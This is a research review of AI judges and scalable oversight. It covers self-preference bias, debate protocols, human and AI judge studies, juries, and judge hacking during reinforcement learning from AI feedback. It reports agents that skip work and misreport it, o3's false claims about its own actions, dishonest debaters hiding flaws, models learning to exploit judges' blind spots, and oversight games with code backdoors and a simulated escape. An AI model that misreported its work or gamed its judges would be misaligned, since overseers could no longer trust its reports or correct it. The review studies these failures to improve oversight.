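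A model may prefer its own work because it is biased or because the work is better, and having two models judge each other cannot show whether the work is better. Suppose model A's work is better than model B's by *g* points, and that A overrates its own work by *a* points and B overrates its own by *b*. A will judge its lead to be *g* + *a*, while B will judge A's lead to be *g* − *b*. The difference between the two verdicts is *a* + *b*. If this is positive, at least one model favors itself, but the difference does not show which one or how good the work is. Finding that out requires an outside standard, such as the one Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on tasks from Epoch's work.

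A model may prefer its own output to better human work for reasons other than favoritism toward itself. It may favor the way AI systems write in general, in which case it would also prefer another model's output to the human work. It may also be too lenient toward weak work, whoever wrote it. *AI for Auto-Research* cites research that traced AI reviewers' apparent preference for AI-written papers mostly to such leniency. For example, suppose experts give human papers an average of 6 and AI papers an average of 4, and an AI judge adds two points to any paper that deserves less than 5. If all the papers are close to these averages, the AI papers gain two points and the human papers gain nothing, although the judge ignores authorship. Adding weak human papers to the test would reveal this, because they would gain two points as well.

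On questions with known answers, researchers can compare how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts another model's. If it accepts its own more often, that is a reason not to let it grade its own work, but it doesn't prove favoritism. A model that gave a wrong answer because it had learned something false would probably accept the same answer when judging, whoever wrote it.

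Using a judge from another developer should reduce any preference for the model's own style, but it would not remove leniency or mistakes that both models share.

### Training models to admit shortcuts

If judges often miss false claims, developers can also try to make the reports more honest. After OpenAI's o3 made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released after that change. When agents using those models left files unopened, they disclosed it 6% of the time, compared with 27% for the three Claude models.

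This does not show that the training failed, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. The situations also differ, since an agent cannot finish an impossible task and has to say so, whereas the agent in the file reviews could have opened the remaining files. A model could learn to admit that it was unable to finish a task without learning to admit that it skipped work it could have done.

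Part of the difficulty is that the model is rewarded for the same report in which it would admit its shortcuts, so admitting them can lower its reward. A developer could instead ask for a separate report after the main one and reward it only for accuracy. The separate report must not affect the score for the main task, or the model would again have a reason to hide its shortcuts. The grader must also be able to check the separate report against a record during training, or the model may learn to write admissions that only sound candid.

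Even an honest model can admit only the problems it has noticed. An agent that left a file unopened could report this accurately because the evidence is in its own record. But in its failed runs, GPT-6 Astra had mistaken a flaw in its setup for a discovery, so asking it to list its shortcuts might well have turned up nothing.

The accuracy of an agent's admissions depends on whether they are true and whether the agent makes them when it should. The small sample in *AgentSWE* is encouraging on the first point, because the records contradicted none of the admissions. However, the agents made these admissions in ordinary reports, without a separate request to confess.

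The evidence is poor for claims about an AI's own work. In Smyth and colleagues' main experiment, agents opened every file in 32% of runs. Among the reviews whose reports admitted no gap, only 37% were complete. An admitted gap should therefore greatly lower a judge's estimate that the review was complete, but the lack of an admission should barely raise it.

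## Debate before a judge who cannot check the facts

An agent that reports on its own work usually has nobody to contradict it. A developer could ask a second model to look for problems in the report and have a judge decide between the two. Researchers study this arrangement, called debate, as a form of scalable oversight, which is any method that lets a weaker judge, human or AI, supervise more capable systems. Developers can also train models on the judge's verdicts, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), but the experiments below involve no training.

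*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two agents. Both answer the same question, then take turns making statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how such a debate could work. A model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model responds by tracing the function step by step. The opponent disputes a single step, which calls a library (code written by someone else). The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.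 The judge then only has to check which version is installed and doesn't have to read the change.

The judge in this example still verifies a claim, because the debate has replaced one that was too big to check with one that is small enough. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, and this continues for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down, so the judge checks only one of them. The path reaches a false claim only if the honest debater can tell, at every level, which of the ten claims is false. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little time could in principle settle extremely long computations this way, but their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

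### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side knew how to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has smaller prime factors. It does, and a quick test proves it, although finding the factors is extremely hard. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake, without saying where.

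Barnes and Christiano think the honest debater could answer the argument in this case by explaining that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found no such answer for the physics questions, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this kind for every question they had studied. Such a debater keeps adding supporting claims that are probably true if its answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. Eventually it is either defending something true or relying on enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

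Random checking doesn't help much. If an argument has 100 necessary steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random finds the false one only 10% of the time. Distrusting every long argument would mean distrusting honest ones too, since they can be just as long. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37% sure that all of them hold.

### Making the other side find the mistake

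Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with prover-estimator debate, in which the honest opponent does not have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that a human can judge directly.

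*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one enormous function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. The estimator can assign low probabilities to the claims that the function works. A prover that doesn't know where the bugs are can't tell which of those estimates are wrong. Its objections are therefore no better than chance, and it gains almost nothing by lying.

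This makes the game harder for honest provers. The estimator can defeat an argument that needs every one of its steps by doubting each step slightly. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. An honest prover who is right is therefore sure to win only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims. An honest estimator can still beat false arguments, on average, whether or not they are stable.

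Independent evidence makes an argument more stable. If a conclusion needs only two of three independent pieces of evidence, and each is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is about 97% likely to stand. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence always allows a stable argument. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge can recognize it. The models that treated three copies of one news report as confirmation would probably not recognize independent evidence reliably.

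An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three members of the team later found and fixed the error. Elizabeth Barnes, who had helped describe the original problem, praised the mathematics but said the method does not solve the original examples. In her view, the difficulty was always to tell a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one, and prover-estimator debate rejects both.

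Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the opponent a simpler job. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and the prover says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the prover must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent that picks at random from the papers said to support the claim therefore has at least a

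(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of picking one that doesn't. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper would be enough to reverse the result, and the opponent might have only a 2% chance of picking it. The rules let the opponent win immediately by showing that the argument is this sensitive.

The chances multiply from level to level. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate exposes a lie at least 1 time in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to expose it with 95% probability, whereas checking every claim at the bottom of three levels with 99 branches each would take nearly a million judgments. This method covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each question and not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that can only ask the judge questions can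 do much better.

These guarantees assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. A judge who is right about 99% of them could still lose every debate if the dishonest side can always steer the argument to the other 1%. When a reader raised this problem, Irving agreed that systematic human bias could break such methods and called it a big issue. Irving also said the two debaters need similar abilities and knowledge, since a much stronger debater could hide flaws from its opponent.

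### Debaters who can quote a hidden text

Most experiments have used a simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads a few rounds of argument and chooses between two answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that early tests with only one or two turns brought no significant gain. The paper's own debates were longer, and the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read.

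In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a similar arrangement with AI debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every set-up.

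Debate helped much less reliably when the judge could already see everything the debaters saw. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges under this condition on tasks such as mathematics and coding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly in these tests, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

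Much of the early gain therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge passages it could not otherwise see. That is still useful for oversight. An agent's log is like the hidden story, and an opponent who has read the log could quote the line that shows a test failing. But the result doesn't show that debate helps a judge reason better about information it already has.

Consultancy is also easy to beat. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. If the consultant chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%. Beating consultancy may show only that debate misleads the judge less than a single advocate assigned a side at random.

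### Contested claims about COVID-19 and the climate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested judges who already had opinions about the subject. The 68 judges were people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued both sides of a claim over three rounds, or argued one assigned side as a consultant. It could cite web pages, including some that contained misinformation. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly before and after the debate or consultancy.

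| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped skeptics and people with mainstream views by about the same amount. Consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate. For skeptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

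Consultants were persuasive even when they were wrong. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, judges corrected 75% of their wrong answers but also abandoned 51% of their right ones. Because most first answers were right, accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

Debate also improved people's calibration, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which people heard a single advocate, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so people's confidence after consultancy was less informative than a constant 50%.

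The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of debate. All 68 people first took part in the consultancy sessions, and the researchers then selected 51 of them for the debates, partly because those 51 had engaged thoughtfully. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and probably more careful. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, but careful judges may gain more from hearing both sides.

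AI judges were about as accurate as human judges in the debates. GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. When the researchers gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, it scored 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. Oddly, the judge became more accurate when told to take on someone else's beliefs, half of them skeptical, and the experiment doesn't explain why. Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

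Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges. A consultant raised the judges' accuracy when arguing for the right answer, sometimes by more than a debate did, but lowered it sharply when arguing for the wrong one. Accuracy was steadier with debate, so its advantage on these claims was mainly protection against a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. Even in debates, GPT-4o's verdicts depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first.

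### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues published a less encouraging result for AI judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each human judge saw only one debate, and about half began with a false general belief about the subject.

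Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group began below 50%, changing answers at random could have improved its accuracy a little, but not to above 50%. The published percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The rise within the debate group is better evidence.

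The table shows results for five AI judges. In the first pair of columns, they used their own beliefs. In the second pair, the instructions gave them a general belief about the subject, which was true for half of the judgments and false for the other half.

| Judge | Own beliefs, before debate | After | Assigned beliefs, before debate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
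| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2's gain with its own beliefs, and the gains by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with assigned beliefs. Three small open-weight models became less accurate with their own beliefs, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would score by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so having an opponent did little to prevent the loss.

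Judges assigned a false belief usually kept it after the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges were right 3.5% of the time before the debate and 20.2% after it. For GPT-5.2, the figure fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Unlike people who hold false beliefs, these models may have kept theirs because they were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave them strong enough reasons to revise it.

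### Why the two studies disagree about AI judges

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Rahman and colleagues' main result for AI judges is that debate beat consultancy, while Carro and colleagues mainly compare each judge's performance before and after debate. Both results can hold for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher after debate (79.0%) than after consultancy (76.6%), but would have done better than either if it had heard no arguments.

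The two studies also differed in what information the debaters had. In the COVID-19 study, they could quote web pages that the judge had not been given. In the later study, they had no privileged information, and the better AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly. A judge that is right 92% of the time can gain at most 8 percentage points, and each persuasive argument for the false side could lower its accuracy. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when the judge must revise a belief.

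This would explain why people gained in both studies. Few of them knew anything about mirror life, so even debaters who relied on memory could tell them something new. The same explanation would not account for why the small open-weight models did so badly, since they also had room to improve. Those models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Claude Opus 4.5 was also a much stronger debater than GPT-4o, which may have made the false side harder to recognize as false.

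The beliefs researchers gave the AI judges also differed in strength between the two studies. In the earlier study, a general view about COVID-19 did not settle whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, and mainstream and skeptical people began with almost the same accuracy. In the later study, the general belief practically gave the judge an answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with a true belief and 13% with a false one. The debate therefore had much more room to affect the AI judges' answers in the earlier study.

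The two studies together suggest a rough test to run before using debate with an AI judge, which is to have the judge answer the questions alone. If it already does well and the debaters know nothing that it doesn't, debate could easily make its answers worse.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Several judges might correct one another's errors.

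Voting helps only if most jurors tend to be right. If three jurors each have an independent 58% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 62% of the time. If each has a 42% chance, the vote is right only 38% of the time. If all three share the same mistake, the vote is no better than a single juror.

When Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges' answers into votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident judges' votes more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individual judges were right about 61% of the time afterward and voting added only 1 to 4 points. Discussion produced no measurable gain, as accuracy in the groups that discussed their answers was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

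However, confidence was a useful signal. When people were at least 85% confident after the debate, they were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments were that confident. An overseer could accept those judgments and send the rest to someone with more time or better information.

AI juries did worse. The researchers assigned beliefs to judges on panels of three or seven, so that the majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false one in the other half. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting did not significantly improve accuracy. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because panels that started with a correct majority switched to the wrong answer during discussion. Using seven judges instead of three did not reliably help.

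Mixed panels of different models got more from discussion. In panels of seven, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical models fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference was clearest for judges who found themselves in a minority:

| Panel of seven | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
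| Different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of identical models, a minority judge was more likely to give in when it was right. Different models may make different mistakes, which would make their agreement better evidence. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so any advantage they had may not come from using different models. The debaters in this study only defended statements the researchers had assigned. They could not search for claims that would fool a whole jury, so the experiment did not test the worst case Voudouris and colleagues worry about.

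### A critic whose claims the judge can test

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when debate helps an AI judge, using programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A critic then says whether it agrees. Both argue for what they believe, so neither has to defend an assigned falsehood. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. It sees the full problem and the solution, so it has all the information it needs to check the answer, but it often lacks the skill.

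In the baseline, the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. This is harder to beat than consultancy with assigned answers, because the proposer is often right. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows, for a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, how often the judge worked through the solution itself instead of summarizing what others had said.

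| Debaters | Judge | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

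The critic made no significant difference in the last two pairings. The gain for Qwen3.5 122B also depended on the instructions and was 7.3 points with simpler ones.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. For example, a critic might offer an input on which the code should fail, and the judge would trace the code on that input. The other two judges often accepted the critic's opinion and stopped checking for themselves. Their critics were also no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from the critics' opinions.

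The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show whether one condition would be enough. The three successful pairings also included the most capable models, so general ability may explain some of the difference. A developer can at least measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

The critic mainly helped judges reject incorrect solutions. In the successful pairings, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in these pairings, so a single independent critique may be enough to grade one answer.

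Judges in the successful pairings scored within 3 points of the critic. A judge that blindly copied the critic would also match its score, and a dishonest critic could easily mislead it. The high rates of checking suggest that these judges did more than copy, but the researchers did not give any critic a reason to mislead them. The results also depend on the judge being able to test an objection. If a critic says that an agent never ran its tests, a judge without the log can only decide whether to trust the critic.

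### A few checks can be worse than none

In a 2026 experiment with Llama 3 models, letting the judge check a few of the debaters' facts made it easier to fool. The experimenter invented three fictional continents and wrote 106 questions about their politics and history. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of the relevant continent, then one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judge could not read the description, but could ask a limited number of questions about whether the description supported particular statements. Another copy of the model, which had the description, answered "yes," "no" or "not addressed."

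The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. The experimenter tried 20 questions in only 39 debates, all with the larger judge. Every other figure comes from 318 debates.

| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter read the debates that the judge had decided correctly when it could not ask questions but wrongly when it could, and found two main causes of the errors. One was that the judge asked about a basically true statement by the honest debater and received a wrong or misleading "no." In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text said that the government had paid, but did not mention whether there had been a dispute. The model should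 have answered "not addressed," but it answered "no," which made the honest debater seem to be lying. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes were of this kind.

In other cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The model confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the debater's whole argument. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind.

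The author concedes that the misleading answers look more like a flaw in the experiment's design than a deep problem with debate. A better fact-checker would presumably have avoided many of them. But even if 60% of the larger judge's extra losses with two questions had disappeared, the dishonest side would still have won about 5% of the time, compared with 1.9% when the judge could ask no questions. This estimate is rough because it treats every extra loss as one of these new mistakes. The second cause is harder to remove because the fact-checker is working correctly, but the judge has checked the wrong thing or concluded too much from the answer.

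The perfect result with 20 questions is less impressive than it looks, because no losses in 39 debates is compatible with a true loss rate of about 7%. The result with no questions may also be inflated. In the one question that the author prints in full, only the correct answer contains specific figures. If that was common, a judge that knew nothing about the continent could often be right by choosing the more detailed answer, and a dishonest debater could fool that judge by inventing figures.

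## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the judge

An AI judge's mistakes matter more when another model learns from its verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes several answers to a question, an AI judge scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The process then repeats with new questions. The judge is usually frozen, meaning it isn't updated during training. Many of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which reinforces an answer only if it scores above the average of the model's answers to the same question.

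Developers use AI judges because many tasks have no automatic test. Google DeepMind researchers give writing quality and open-ended research as examples in a post about their study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They add that a single attempt at a long agent task can be millions of tokens long, far too much for people to read quickly.

### A small hole in a good judge

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those. One answer in a hundred is wrong in an unusual way that the judge accepts 95% of the time. The judge rejects 95% of the other wrong answers. Overall, the judge is right about 92% of the time and accepts about 7% of the wrong answers.

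Training changes the mix of answers because peculiar answers receive an average reward of 0.95, while right answers receive 0.90. The model therefore maximizes its reward by giving only peculiar answers. If it does so, the same judge is right 5% of the time. Winning approval through a judge's errors is called judge hacking, and the judge's average accuracy before training does little to predict it.

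Whether training finds such a hole depends on the model as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first flaw a model will exploit from the number of rewards it can expect to earn at each training step,

N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers with the flaw, and f is the judge's false acceptance rate for that flaw. With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about six rewards. A flaw that passes 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns fewer than one.

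The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems against seven judges, each of which could compare the model's answer with the correct one. Known flaws hardly ever appeared in this model's answers, so they first trained it on examples containing 14 of these flaws at different rates. The model then exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest predicted number of rewards in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false acceptance rate in only six.

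The judges' overall accuracy did not predict which flaws the model would exploit. It scored 0.379 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This comparison is slightly unfair, since each judge has only one accuracy figure, which cannot rank the flaws within a run. But accuracy also ranked two related judges in the wrong order. On hard problems, the model exploited the 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs but the 93.3% accurate judge in only one.

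All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these, a bad answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so it counts about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard tasks. Patching the judge gave little protection. In two runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first, but the model exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the unpatched judge.

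### School mathematics against frozen judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who studied tool listings) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, without planting any flaws. The judges were mostly larger models from four families. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and had to classify the solution immediately as right or wrong. The table shows results before training and after 150 steps, on 200 problems not used in training.

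| Judge | Trained model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% | 30% | 60% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |

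With the 3B judge, acceptance rose by 34 percentage points while accuracy fell by 8. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have thought training was going well.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted looked like ordinary schoolwork. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the solution. A reader can check the sum in a few seconds, but this judge could not work anything out before answering, so in effect it judged how credible the solution looked.

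Wang classified 220 wrong-looking answers that the judges had accepted. The model had set the problem up incorrectly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54, and misread a quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones, so the model had not learned to pad its answers.

To test whether the judges caused the poor results, Wang repeated the training but rewarded the models for matching the correct answers. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so training on the judges' scores had prevented a real improvement. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. It might not have improved under any reward in so short a run, but the training method alone probably doesn't explain why its accuracy fell to 25% or lower under the weaker judges.

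### The judge's ability or its lead over the model

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be hacked less deeply. Wang measured this ability as the chance that a judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, and depth of hacking as the share of the possible increase in false acceptances that had occurred by the end of training. For example, the 3B judge's false acceptance rate with the 0.5B model rose from 27% to 86%, about 81% of the possible increase. Across 12 pairings of a judge with a trained model, the correlation between ability and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

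A rival account holds that what matters is how far the judge is ahead of the trained model, or behind it. Its best-known support is Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer is rated G and its opponent H, the overseer wins with probability

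1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers had models play four games and estimated how skill at each game depends on general ability. They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company.

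These results don't consistently favor the gap account. In debate and the escape game, more capable overseers did better but more capable opponents did not, which suggests that the overseer's ability mattered most. In the backdoor game, more capable opponents won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect. None of the models trained against an overseer, so none had thousands of attempts to learn its weaknesses.

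Separating the two accounts requires comparisons in which the better judge has the smaller lead. Wang chose two in advance. In one, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, so under the gap account hacking should take at least as long with the 3B judge. But hacking reached half its possible depth after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 with the 7B judge. In the other comparison, it took 19 steps with the weaker judge and 37 with the stronger one.

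Twelve pairings are too few to show whether the depth of hacking is more closely related to the judge's ability or to the gap. The correlation was stronger with ability (−0.69) than with the gap (−0.30), but the interval for the difference reaches zero. The two measures also overlap, because Wang calculated the gap from the judge's ability and the trained model's accuracy, and there were only two trained models. Ability also doesn't fully explain the depth of hacking, which varied by model family among judges of similar size. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen judges gave up 37% of the possible increase, Llama judges 67% and OLMo-2 judges 85%.

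The largest omission is a judge that is clearly weaker than the model it scores. Only one judge was smaller than its trained model, and it could solve the problems about as well (58.5% against 61%). When the DeepMind study weakened its judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the trained model hacked it faster. But both accounts predict that result, because weakening a judge while keeping the same trained model reduces both the judge's ability and its lead over the model.

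The dispute matters to a developer who plans to use this year's model to judge next year's. If a judge's reliability depends only on its own ability, a judge that works now should keep working as the trained models improve. If reliability depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the trained model's, the same judge will eventually fail.

### Mistakes that other judges also accept

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 4B wrote answers to school mathematics problems, judged them itself, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%.

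Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. Between the first round and the next, the share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree still accepted 55%. When that panel was used as the reward, its false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The three model families came from different developers but were not independent in Goldman's sense, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. Wang found less carryover between judges. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge had little effect on a Llama judge, though some that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge.

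How badly a judge can overrate a model depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model's accuracy is a, the judge's false acceptance rate is f, and the judge rejects a share m of right answers, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × m.

A judge can overrate a model by at most 1 − a, where a is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The limit is 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. In Zhou's experiments, the judge overrated the model by about 74 points when the model could not reason and 9 points when it could, and slightly underrated it on a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly.

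Telling the judge to recompute the answer left its false acceptance rate at 72%. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed solution reduced the rate to about 1%, even though the judge could still see that solution. When Zhou used a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed solution, and rewarded only matching answers, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training.

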